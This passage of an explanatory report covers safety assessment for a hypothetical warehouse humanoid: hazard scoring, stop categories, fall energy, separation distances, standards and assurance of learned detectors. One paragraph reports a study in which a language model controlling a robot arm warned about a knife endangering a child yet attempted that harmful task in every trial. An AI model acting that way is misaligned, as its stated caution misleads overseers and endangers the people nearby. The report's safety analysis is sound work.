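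Even the scored entries are uncertain. The score for a dangerous restart, for example, depends on how often people forget to check for someone still inside the enclosure, which nobody has measured. Workers go in four times a day for 300 days a year, or 1,200 times a year. Suppose two people go in on one occasion in 50, and the person leaving forgets to check for the other on one in 100 of those occasions. That would produce a dangerous restart about once every four years, which gives the likelihood of 2 in the table. If people forget one time in 20, it would happen more than once a year, and the score would rise from 8 to 12, the same as for the robot falling.

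Multiplying the grades also ranks a broken toe above an event that could kill several people, because the dropped tote scores 6 and the battery fire 4. The operator should review every hazard that could kill before sorting the list by score. The scores are still useful for deciding what to work on first and for exposing disagreements between assessors, but they are poor evidence that a risk is acceptable.

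Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, point out that the scoring methods in a technical report accompanying ISO 12100 contain subjective elements. They also cite research in which practitioners often reported knowing too little about work shared with robots. Their alternative calculates the danger continuously from the distance to the person, the robot's speed and direction, and how far the person's head is turned away from the robot. Each factor becomes a number between 0 and 1, and head direction counts double:

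total = (distance + speed + 2 × head direction) / 4

With assumed values of 0.1 for distance and 0.55 for speed, the total is about 0.16 when the worker faces the robot and 0.66 when the worker looks away. The team tried the method on two recordings of an arm handing an object to a person, one safe and one dangerous. The speed values were almost identical, but the distance value stayed high for much longer in the dangerous one.

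The calculation is repeatable, but people chose the weights. It also suits fixed arms better than humanoids. The total is zero whenever the robot moves more slowly than a threshold, typically 250 mm/s, so a humanoid standing still over a kneeling worker would score zero even though it could fall on the worker.

### Hazard counts from two care robots

Published analyses of a single robot application give an idea of how much work this involves. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation. Radiographers, engineers and patient representatives helped map the procedure, which the team divided into 18 actions and decisions.

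The team then applied a method called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). At each step, they considered whether the robot might fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or use a wrong value. Their tables list 77 such deviations, 33 of them rated high. In one, the robot lets go while the patient is still leaning on it.

The team applied STPA to the people involved and listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, plus seven common errors such as trusting the automation too much. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing, rather than from a broken component. The team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight more.

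One of the new requirements would also suit the warehouse. After any interruption, the mammography robot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned path before it moves. After a jam, the humanoid should likewise recheck the conveyor, because the worker may have moved the totes.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, an earlier study by Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, reported 105 hazards from robot errors, using SHARD with software flow diagrams, and 41 from user errors, using STPA. They found that SHARD suited the software's sequence of steps but treated human behaviour superficially. One researcher carried out the analysis and another looked for its weaknesses, a simple precaution that the warehouse could copy. The study also found that both methods had neglected harm to relatives, pets and other bystanders. In the warehouse, the equivalent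 might be a lorry driver who comes over to help with a jam.

These totals cannot show which robot is more dangerous or which method is better. Both teams used SHARD for the robot and STPA for the people, so the two methods were used to find different things. Dividing a job into smaller steps also produces more entries. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the procedure and judged severity by opinion. They describe their results as a starting point for testing, with no guarantee of safety.

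### When nobody can list the robot's functions

All these analyses start from a known set of steps. The hypothetical humanoid has one because the fleet software only sends it commands to move a tote, but a robot that accepts free-form instructions has no such set. Even a vocabulary of 20 actions, 50 objects and 30 places allows 30,000 different instructions, and the risk of each can also depend on who is standing nearby. Most of these instructions would be harmless, but an action and an object that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together, so checking each word separately is not enough.

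*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that picks out the important elements of an instruction and looks up their physical properties in a set of rules written by experts. A language model then works out how up to three risk factors could combine to cause harm. For a robot carrying hot soup near a child, the system found that an emergency stop to avoid the child could spill the soup and scald them.

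In a second stage, the model writes a safety requirement based on the hazard, relevant parts of the safety standard for personal care robots and the limits of the robot's hardware. For the soup, the requirement was to limit how sharply the robot brakes; a speed limit alone would not have solved the problem.

The team tested ARGOS on 48 household situations, which it expanded into 365 hazard scenarios. Another language model graded the results out of 10. For finding rare or hidden risks, ARGOS scored 8.21, compared with 6.73 for the same model with a simple prompt and 6.57 with a prompt to reason step by step about the physics. Three human reviewers graded a sample of 108 scenarios and also put ARGOS first on this measure, with 7.26 against 6.43 for the simple prompt and 5.29 for the step-by-step prompt.

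The automated judge's grades were about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers'. It also graded step-by-step reasoning slightly higher than the simple prompt, while the humans clearly preferred the simple prompt. They called some of the step-by-step output "Correct Nonsense". One analysis of carrying hot water repeated the risk of slipping six times in different words. An assessor who receives a long, fluent hazard list from a language model could also overrate it by mistaking its length for thoroughness.

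Adding the text of a standard did not help by itself. When the system had the standard but no physical properties, its requirements scored 6.90 for logical soundness, below the plain model's 7.28.

These results suggest that ARGOS can help experts think of more hazards, as Chen and colleagues intend. They do not show how many hazards it misses, because the test had no independent list of real hazards to compare against. The expert rules are also finite, so a property that nobody wrote down can go unnoticed. Newer language models would probably write better scenarios, but their output would also have to be checked against an independent list before it could support a claim that every hazard had been found.

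Another approach is to check each instruction just before the robot carries it out. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks for four kinds of hazard at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the user. Fixed rules then approve the instruction, reject it or refer it to a person. If the model finds a hazard that matches none of the human-written templates, the robot has to wait. In tests that included 230 instructions, the system accepted far fewer unsafe or defective ones than the alternatives while still accepting most harmless ones. But it approves an instruction by default if no rule stops it, so it can approve a hazardous instruction when the model misses the hazard.

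The operator of the hypothetical warehouse can avoid most of this difficulty by disabling spoken and typed instructions and letting the robot accept only tote-moving jobs from the fleet software. This is a design measure in ISO 12100's terms, and it removes nothing the robot needs because the job never changes. The operator could still use a language model to suggest scenarios for the hazard log, as long as a named person checks each one and nobody treats a hazard's absence from the output as evidence that it cannot happen.

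## Stopping a robot that can fall and keeping people out of its reach

A fall onto a worker has the highest score in the hypothetical warehouse's hazard log, and cutting the robot's power can make it fall. The safety case has to explain how the robot will stop instead, what happens if that stop fails, and how far away people need to be until it has stopped.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

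A category 0 stop makes a walking humanoid fall. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. His company sells controllers for more gradual responses, so he has an interest in the argument, but the physics is not in dispute. Locking the joints doesn't help much, because a rigid robot can still tip over. Prather and Keller warn that an assessor must assume a humanoid's pose is unstable even with every joint braked and the power off.

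The category 1 stop on earlier versions of Digit removes power once the robot has halted, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). If the robot is standing upright when it loses power, the stop only delays its fall, so a category 1 stop has to end in a posture that the robot can hold without power.

A category 2 stop prevents a fall as long as the robot can balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell in which a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, moves cubes beside a conveyor. When someone breaks a light beam or presses the emergency stop, the robot halts and stands still. The team only "tentatively" compares this to a category 1 stop because it has not established whether and when the power goes off. Until the team establishes this, the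 stop is closer to category 2 and would not meet the rule for emergency stops.

### How hard the robot would fall

A simple model shows what an unpowered fall could do. It treats the hypothetical robot as a rigid, uniform rod that is 1.81 m long, has a mass of 129 kg and pivots about its feet. Its centre of mass is then about 0.9 m above the floor. As the rod goes down, it converts its height into energy of movement:

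energy = mass × gravity × height = 129 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1,100 J

This is 17 times the robot's kinetic energy of about 65 J when walking at 1.0 m/s. A lower speed limit may make a fall less likely, but it barely changes how hard the robot lands. A full tote held at the same height would add 200 J to the energy of the fall.

The top of a falling rod moves faster than its middle. For a uniform rod that pivots at one end and falls flat, the speed of the tip is:

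head speed = √(3 × gravity × length) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7 m/s

The fall starts slowly because gravity has little leverage on a rod that is nearly upright. From rest at a lean of 5 degrees, the rod takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor. In the first 0.7 seconds it only tips from 5 degrees to 20, so a person nearby may not notice the fall until it is more than half over. From 10 degrees, the fall takes about one second.

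The model assumes that the feet do not slide, the joints do not bend, the motors offer no resistance and nothing pushes the robot. A real humanoid's knees would probably buckle, which would bring the body down closer to the feet, and friction in the gears would absorb some of the energy. Other simplifications make the model underestimate the danger, because a robot that is already moving forward falls sooner and one with its arms stretched out covers more floor. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* gives Digit 5's maximum reach as 2.2 m, compared with a height of 1.81 m.

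The figures are enough to show that a fall could kill, but results from the maker's own fall tests should replace them. There is no accident record to check the figures against. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, makers said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

### Stopping without a fall, or with a gentler one

The robot could halt and stay on its feet, as the G1 does in the Siemens cell. To do that, it needs working motors, balance sensors and a balance controller, and enough grip under its feet. Braking too hard can topple it. According to Ding and colleagues, a robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, while one in mid-step first has to put its foot down in a suitable place.

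The team cut communication with the G1 twelve times, for example by switching off the wireless access point, and each time the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A lost signal is a fairly mild fault because everything on the robot still works. If a knee motor fails or the balance controller crashes, the robot may not be able to stand.

Sometimes a robot with no faults is already too far off balance to stop upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a simulated G1 to stop, along with two estimators of whether stopping was still possible. One predicts the chance of success from the outcomes of earlier attempts. The other scores the danger and was trained using the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few readings. Otherwise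 it goes down with its joints resisting the movement.

The simulated robot stopped without falling from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 m/s. When the estimators approved a stop, it succeeded 99.78% of the time, and they wrongly approved 3.89% of the states from which stopping failed. If these two figures come from the same tests, the estimators must have rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped. Each of these rejections would cause an unnecessary fall, which matters a great deal if someone is standing beside the robot.

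*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that makes a similar judgement earlier. It checks throughout the job whether the robot could still stop safely, and triggers the stop before the chance of a safe stop gets too low. The team also ran it on a real G1. The monitor has to learn a particular task and stopping routine, so it would suit a robot that does nothing but move totes.

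A robot that has sat down properly no longer needs power to stay put, which is a large advantage over standing still. Its motors and balance controller have to work only for the few seconds it takes to sit, and ordinary switches can then cut the power. According to TecnoAndroid, Digit 5 moves aside or stands still when it detects a person at a distance, and it can squat and sit if the person comes very close. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, described the computer behind this response as part of the safety case the company is building. To sit, the robot needs clear floor and somewhere to put the tote, and a knee that seizes halfway down could stop it from finishing.

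A robot that can't avoid falling may still be able to influence how it falls. David Reger, founder of the German maker Neura Robotics, told Mint that the company's 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like a demolished building. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used learned software on a G1 to predict when a fall had become unavoidable and then move the body to soften the impact, with the aim of protecting the robot's hardware. A movement that saves an expensive camera could also swing an arm into a bystander, so the safety case would need separate tests of where the robot lands and what it hits. Such software also needs power, so after a complete power failure only passive features such as springs, gear friction and padding can help.

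The remaining option is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Cutting the power is then a sensible way to stop the robot, provided that the whe
 brakes engage when power is lost and the gripper does not drop its load. Dexmate's co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall", but an assessor would still want to see it tested with a full load at full reach. A robot that balances on two wheels does not have this advantage, because it needs power to stay upright, as a legged robot does.

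ISO 12100 puts design changes ahead of all other ways of reducing risk. The safety case for the hypothetical warehouse should therefore explain why a robot that works on flat concrete needs legs. Legs may be justified if the robot has to step over obstacles or fit into spaces too narrow for a stable base, but not just because someone wants to own a humanoid.

### Performance levels and why balance has none

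A performance level (PL) grades how reliably a control system carries out a safety function, from a to e, with e the most reliable. Each level corresponds to a range of rates for dangerous failures, which are those that would leave the safety function unable to work when someone needed it. For PL d, heise online gives a probability of between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. If the hypothetical robot works 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, the higher rate means one dangerous failure in about 167 years on average. The failure could cause harm only if someone needed the safety function before anyone noticed the failure.

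Prather and Keller write that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, typically requires PL d for the safety functions that deal with the highest risks. The safety controller in Agility's earlier Digit has functions at that level. The grade applies to functions such as recognising the stop signal and acting on it, so it does not mean that the robot will fall less than once in a million hours.

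Ding and colleagues compare the humanoid's emergency stop with that of an ordinary machine, for which they cite a Siemens calculation. In the ordinary machine, the stop button and its monitoring contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5, and the two contactors that switch off the motors about 1.5. The total of roughly 7.4 easily meets PL e. In the humanoid cell, a radio link and the robot's own balance software replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for the link and software, so the complete chain has no performance level, however good the button and controller are. The team calls this the "fail-passive gap" because ordinary machines become safe passively when the power goes off.

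More testing may not produce the missing number, because a rate per hour describes balance poorly. Prather and Keller explain that whether a robot stays upright depends on its posture, the floor and any push it receives, and that it can fall even when nothing is broken. They suggest measuring how often a behaviour succeeds, as developers of self-driving cars do for failures that occur when nothing is broken. No published standard yet contains tests for this. The American mobile robot standard R15.08-1 requires stable travel, but it covers only loads that are too heavy or too far from the robot's base.

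If the warehouse robot failed to stop as often as Long's simulated G1 did, the assumed 1,200 jam-clearing stops a year would cause about 43 falls. That estimate is probably too high because the warehouse robot usually stops from a slow walk between totes. But even if 99.9% of stops succeeded, it would still fall about once a year.

In the fenced phase, the integrator does not have to rely on any of these numbers because of the gate lock. If the robot falls while sitting down, or never sits, the gate stays shut and the people outside are safe, though the warehouse loses some working time. The safety function is now the lock rather than the robot's balance, and the integrator can build the lock from conventional parts and calculate its performance level. Workers would still need a procedure for reaching a robot that has fallen and cannot confirm its posture.

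### How much distance a person needs

Without a locked gate, safety depends on distance. The robot has to detect a person early enough to stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, adds up six distances to find the minimum separation:

separation = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's travel while stopping + intrusion + error in the person's position + error in the robot's position

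The first covers how far the person walks from when they come too close until the robot halts. The next two cover how far the robot moves in that time. Intrusion allows for a body part, such as an outstretched arm, that gets past the sensors before they register it. The last two allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

We assume that the hypothetical robot walks straight towards the person at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows steadily to a halt over 1.5 seconds. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed for a walking adult in ISO 13855, the general standard for placing safeguards. We also assume values for the three allowances.

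| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 1.6 m/s × 1.7 s | 2.72 m |
| Robot walks on while reacting | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.20 m |
| Robot slows to a halt | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 1.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Intrusion by an arm the sensors miss | Assumed | 0.85 m |
| Error in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| Error in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
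| **Minimum separation** | | **4.67 m** |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking, so stopping the robot faster is the most effective way to reduce it. Each tenth of a second saved cuts 16 cm from the person's travel alone. But a humanoid can't simply brake harder, because a sudden stop may make it fall.

The sum assumes that a halted robot is harmless. A humanoid might fall during the stop or just after it, so we could add the length of floor it would cover, which is 1.81 m in the rod model and raises the separation to 6.48 m. This addition is an illustration, and no published standard requires it. Prather and Keller describe a similar zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height and a shape that changes with its velocity, but they say explicitly that they do not recommend it as a requirement. The draft ISO 25785-1 may deal with the problem differently.

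Even 6.48 m does not cover every fall. If the robot starts to topple just as it halts, it takes another 1.3 seconds to land. A person who keeps walking covers 2.1 m in that time, which is more than the 1.81 m added for the fall. Most people would stop if they saw the robot topple, but the formula is meant to protect someone who is looking the other way.

In the Siemens cell, which measures 3 by 1.5 m, the required safety distance is longer than the shorter side. Ding and colleagues use the shorter formula from ISO 13855, which multiplies the approach speed by the total stopping time and adds an allowance for intrusion. They measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the G1 to stop and put the worst total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, before the allowance is added. The total appears to include only the usual wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the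 delay reached the 192 milliseconds that the system tolerates before it treats the signal as lost, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 m. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain, so the team limits its speed and route.

### Contact limits and the 2025 robot standard

A collaborative arm can work beside a person without a fence, and is allowed to touch them, if the force and pressure of contact stay within limits for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 bases these limits on the onset of pain. Designers meet them with light, rounded, slow-moving arms that stop on contact.

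These limits are now part of the main standard. ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, and A3 published the American version, R15.06-2025, that September to replace the 2012 edition. According to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025), the revision incorporates ISO/TS 15066, clarifies the requirements for functional safety, and groups robots into classes with corresponding safety functions and tests. It also adds guidance on cybersecurity, grippers and loading by hand.

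The standard is closely tied to stable machines, as one of its new terms shows. The revision replaces "safety-rated monitored stop" with "monitored standstill", in which a robot keeps its power while a safety system checks that it stays still. If an arm moves when it shouldn't, the system can cut the power. A standing humanoid sways all the time, and cutting its power in response to an unexpected movement would make it fall.

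The contact limits have the same weakness. They work because the controller can reduce the force by slowing or stopping the motors, but in a fall gravity supplies the force, and stopping the motors does not reduce it. A fall also involves far more energy. Part of an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.5 m/s carries 1.25 J, about 1/900 of the falling rod's energy. After the impact, the robot may pin the person to the floor with up to its full weight of about 1,270 newtons until somebody lifts it with a hoist.

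Prather and Keller say suitable contact limits for humanoids are completely unknown, because nobody has worked out how the force of an impact from one would spread over a person's body. They add that the existing limits cover people who deliberately work with a robot. Applying them to a passer-by would skip the risk assessment that accidental contact needs.

Padding could reduce the harm from a fall, but the available evidence concerns damage to robots. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports tests in which a humanoid called PM01 fell after slips, power losses and collisions with obstacles. A soft protective layer reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. The robot kept working, but 10 megapascals is about the pressure of a 100 kg weight resting on one square centimetre. Limits on contact force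 remain useful for the humanoid's hands and arms while it is standing securely, but in the hypothetical safety case they cannot count as protection against a fall.

### Choosing safeguards for the warehouse

Of the available safeguards, only a fence can hold back a falling robot, but it has to be high enough. In the rod model, the robot's head will go over a waist-high (1.0 m) fence unless its feet stay at least 1.5 m away. In an enclosure 10 feet (3.05 m) wide, that would leave the robot a strip about 3 cm wide to walk in. The hypothetical warehouse should therefore use a fence taller than the robot holding a tote, and the integrator should show that the fence can absorb an impact of at least 1,100 J.

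The gate needs a lock as well as a switch. With only a switch, a person could open the gate and walk 2.72 m, nearly the full width of the enclosure, before the robot stopped.

Floor scanners sweep a laser beam across an area at about ankle height. Like light curtains, they don't block the movement of totes and people. Manufacturers sell certified versions of both, so the integrator can calculate how reliably they will detect someone. But neither can hold back a robot or a flying tote, and both protect people only if the robot stops properly. A fixed scanner covers only one area, so it suits a workstation better than a robot that roams the aisles.

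Onboard sensors travel with the robot, and Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves, according to Claims Journal. The most obvious weakness is that the sensors can't detect people hidden behind obstacles. If a person steps out from behind racking 2 m ahead while the robot is walking towards them, they will meet in about 0.8 seconds, less than half the time the robot needs to react and stop. The robot would have to slow down before every blind corner or receive a signal from a sensor mounted there. TecnoAndroid reports that Agility's fleet software can communicate with customers' existing safety systems, which might make corner sensors practical.

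Makers can certify onboard detection for some machines. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced PL d for all the safety functions of a fast arm that works without a fence and adjusts its speed when something comes near. The certificate covers an arm with a 0.9 m reach that cannot topple onto anyone, although the company presents the technology as suitable for robots of any form. Ding and colleagues left their G1's laser-based obstacle stop out of their safety argument because nobody had established its performance level. Digit 5's detection also relies on learned software, which needs its own evidence.

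Removing the fence would free less floor than it seems to, because the robot has to stop whenever someone comes within 6.48 m of it. A circle of that radius covers 132 square metres, about seven times the area of the 10-by-20-foot enclosure that Agility's Daniel Diez complained about. People can walk through the circle, but a busy aisle might leave the robot little time to work.

The robot may also not have time to sit down before someone reaches it. If we assume it takes three seconds to sit after halting, a person walking towards it covers another 4.8 m in that time, so the robot would have to detect them about 9.5 m away. If it detects them any closer, they could arrive while it is still standing or halfway down. In the unfenced phase, the robot should therefore start to sit as soon as someone appears to be heading for it, and the site should have marked walkways that keep passers-by outside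 the 6.48 m circle.

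## What can be claimed for software that learned from data

Without the fence, the hypothetical robot has to detect an approaching person from about 9.5 m away, and its detection software probably learned what people look like from labelled images. The writer of the safety case can either base the whole safety claim on an independent guard, claiming nothing for the learned software, or rely partly on that software and find evidence for it.

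A humanoid may contain learned software in several places. A person detector finds people in camera images, a learned policy may control how the robot grips and carries a tote, and the balance controller may have learned to walk in simulation. An engineer can read a conventional program and find the rule that makes the robot stop, but a trained network consists of thousands or billions of numbers, no single one of which represents that rule.

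A model can answer questions about safety well and still act unsafely, so good answers should not be treated as evidence of safe behaviour. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that controlled a low-cost robot arm. In text, the model warned that a knife in a toy basket could cut a child, and it mostly suggested keeping such items separate and asking an adult. When it controlled the arm, it attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials. It completed the task in four trials and was too clumsy to complete it in the others, so a better arm would probably have done more harm.

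### Two ways to prevent a collision in a nuclear pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) sets out both options for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The robot navigates with a learned image classifier, and the main hazard is that it hits the pond wall or something stored in the water. Britain's nuclear regulator and the operator of the Sellafield site commented on the work.

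Their Method 1 surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a safety relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The robot can't steer around the obstacle, but the guard is so simple that an engineer can predict what it will do and calculate how often it will fail. The ordinary navigation still has to be reasonably good, because if the whiskers stopped the robot too often, the switches would wear out and the operator might be tempted to disable them.

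Method 2 lets the robot steer away or reverse. It adds a second sensor, such as sonar or a laser scanner, that runs conventional software. If either the classifier or this sensor detects an obstacle, a separate controller chooses an evasive action from a set of written rules. Because the rules are explicit, a program called a model checker can check the combinations of conditions and actions for any that break a safety requirement. A timer would cut the propellers if the evasive action came too late.

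Even Method 2 makes no safety claim for the image classifier, because Anderson and Dennis did not think one was feasible. The method's safety claim relies instead on the second sensor and the verified rules.

When they wrote, they were reasonably certain that Method 1 was usable, and they expected Method 2 to become feasible in the medium term. Their software for checking the rules was an academic tool that depended on the Java programming language, but a nuclear site would want a language and operating system made for safety-critical work. They also knew of no tool that could check both the actual code and its timing. They considered the method sound and saw the lack of suitable languages and tools as the obstacle.

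The fence in the hypothetical warehouse serves the same purpose as the whiskers. Whiskers themselves would not suit a humanoid, because it needs power to stay upright. For the unfenced phase, the integrator could copy Method 2 by adding a certified laser scanner to the robot's cameras and letting either one trigger a stop. That would strengthen the case that the robot can detect people, but the stop would still depend on the robot keeping its balance.

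### Taking a person detector through AMLAS

A scanner that sweeps at ankle height may miss somebody leaning out from a shelf, so the operator may also want to rely on learned software that detects people in the camera images. The York method, AMLAS, divides the justification for such a detector into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim, and a failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. The warehouse entries below are assumed.

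| Stage | What the developers do | Person detector in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned part must meet | Detect anyone in view within 9.5 m, early enough for the robot to sit down |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable performance and robustness | Limits on missed people, false alarms and position error, for any posture and from 200 to 1,000 lux |
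| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the examples | Images from the robot's camera height, including people who kneel or carry totes |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, record the decisions and run internal tests | Compare candidates on images kept out of training |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data its developers have not seen | A separate team collects difficult cases |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test it with the rest of the system | Run it on a walking robot and measure its delay |

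AMLAS mainly covers software that learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error, as many walking controllers do.

The choice of measure at stage 2 matters. One example requirement from Hawkins and colleagues is that a detector should identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If only 5% of the warehouse robot's images contained a person, software that never reported anyone would be 95% accurate and would pass. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and the warehouse needs separate limits for missed people and false alarms. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but stops the robot more often, and the robot could fall each time it stops.

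At stage 3, the developers check whether the images are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Completeness quickly becomes difficult because the number of combinations multiplies with each condition. In an example about road signs, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations. In the warehouse, six postures, five kinds of lighting, five degrees of obstruction, four distances and four types of clothing would produce 2,400. The developers are unlikely to have images of every combination, but they should know which are missing and explain why each gap is acceptable.

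Labels need similar care. The label for a person should mark the body part nearest the robot, such as an outstretched hand, because any error there reduces the real separation distance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote.

The verification images have to stay hidden from the developers. If they know that the detector misses a man in a grey jacket beside the third rack, they can train it on that image without fixing the wider problem with grey clothing. The team that collects these images should look for realistic scenes that could make the detector fail, such as a worker kneeling with low winter sun behind them.

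Field experience shows how such failures arise. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes several ways of detecting people near orchard vehicles. One detected the reflective strips on high-visibility vests and worked well up to 4 m, but it failed if something hid the strips. Laser sensors returned only a few points per person even at 10 m. A camera-based classifier seemed to work on test data but did less well in the field. Another camera method, which traced each person's outline, performed well. The warehouse needs detection at 9.5 m, so a vest detector with a 4 m range could serve only as a backup there.

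### Why a score per image is not a failure rate per hour

Suppose the finished detector misses a person in 1% of test images. To estimate how often the robot will fail to notice someone, the operator also needs to know how many people approach, how many images the robot takes of each one, and whether the misses are scattered or clustered.

A detector that looks poor on single images can meet a demanding target when the system combines several images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the calculation for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The target is fewer than two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000.

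But the misses are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Successive images show nearly the same scene, and a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image. He uses the calculation only to set requirements, and says developers must verify the finished system with realistic, correlated data.

The difference is very large in the warehouse. We assume that 20 people an hour approach the robot and that it takes five images of each person before it has to react. The robot fails to notice a person only if it misses them in all five images.

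If the misses are independent: 20 × 0.01⁵ = 0.000000002 missed people per hour

If the same people are missed every time: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 missed people per hour

The same 1% score is consistent with one missed person in 500 million hours and with four in every 20-hour day. The robot won't necessarily injure a person it misses, since it may be walking the other way, but no safety case can rest on a number that uncertain. The developers need to test whole approaches by many different people and count how many people the robot never detects.

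To match performance level d's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the detector could overlook only one approach in 20 million.

Even the score per image takes a lot of data to establish. With Pai's chosen margins, a conservative formula requires at least 26,393 independent samples. A thousand frames of one worker walking past would not count as a thousand samples, because the frames are not independent.

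### What a certificate for the detector would cover

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, much as other machine standards use performance levels. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the hardware. For conventional software, assessors check that developers wrote down each requirement, traced it to the code and tested it. This process works poorly for a learned detector, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise a kneeling person".

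ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses functional safety and AI, but as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. NVIDIA describes TS 22440 as upcoming and says it is the convenor for both that document and IEC 61508. An assessor should know that NVIDIA also sells a platform for meeting these standards, though companies often help write the standards for their own products.

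That platform, Halos for Robotics, combines a computer called IGX Thor with safety software. The computer has more than 22,000 mechanisms for detecting hardware faults and a separate safety section with its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA rates this section as capable of SIL 3. These features are useful evidence that the computer will detect its own hardware faults. However, a detector running on the computer can fail to recognise a kneeling worker when the hardware has no fault, and these mechanisms would not catch that failure.

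Agility is building the computer and some of the software into Digit's human detection system. It is also using NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, an accredited body that checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos components correctly and met the relevant safety, AI and cybersecurity requirements. The laboratory issues an inspection certificate, which the customer takes to an independent certifier such as TÜV Rheinland. When Quartz reported the launch, Digit still had to go through inspection and final certification. If Digit passed the inspection, the certifier would not have to reassess the whole platform, but the warehouse would still need to know which lighting conditions, distances and human postures Agility had tested the detector on.

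Halos also includes a design for using cameras mounted around a building. One part of the software checks for blocked cameras and for images unlike the detector's training data. If it finds a problem, the robot goes back to using its own safety sensors. NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift whose sensors wrongly detect trailer walls as obstacles. When the cameras show no workers in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions so that it can work faster. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept.

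Muting makes the safety claim depend much more on the learned detector, because the forklift's own protection is off if the detector misses a worker. At the hypothetical warehouse, the integrator should use corner cameras only to add stops and never to cancel them. If the cameras then missed a person, the robot's own sensors would work as before, though extra false alarms would still waste time and might cause falls.

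### Checking and overruling a learned policy

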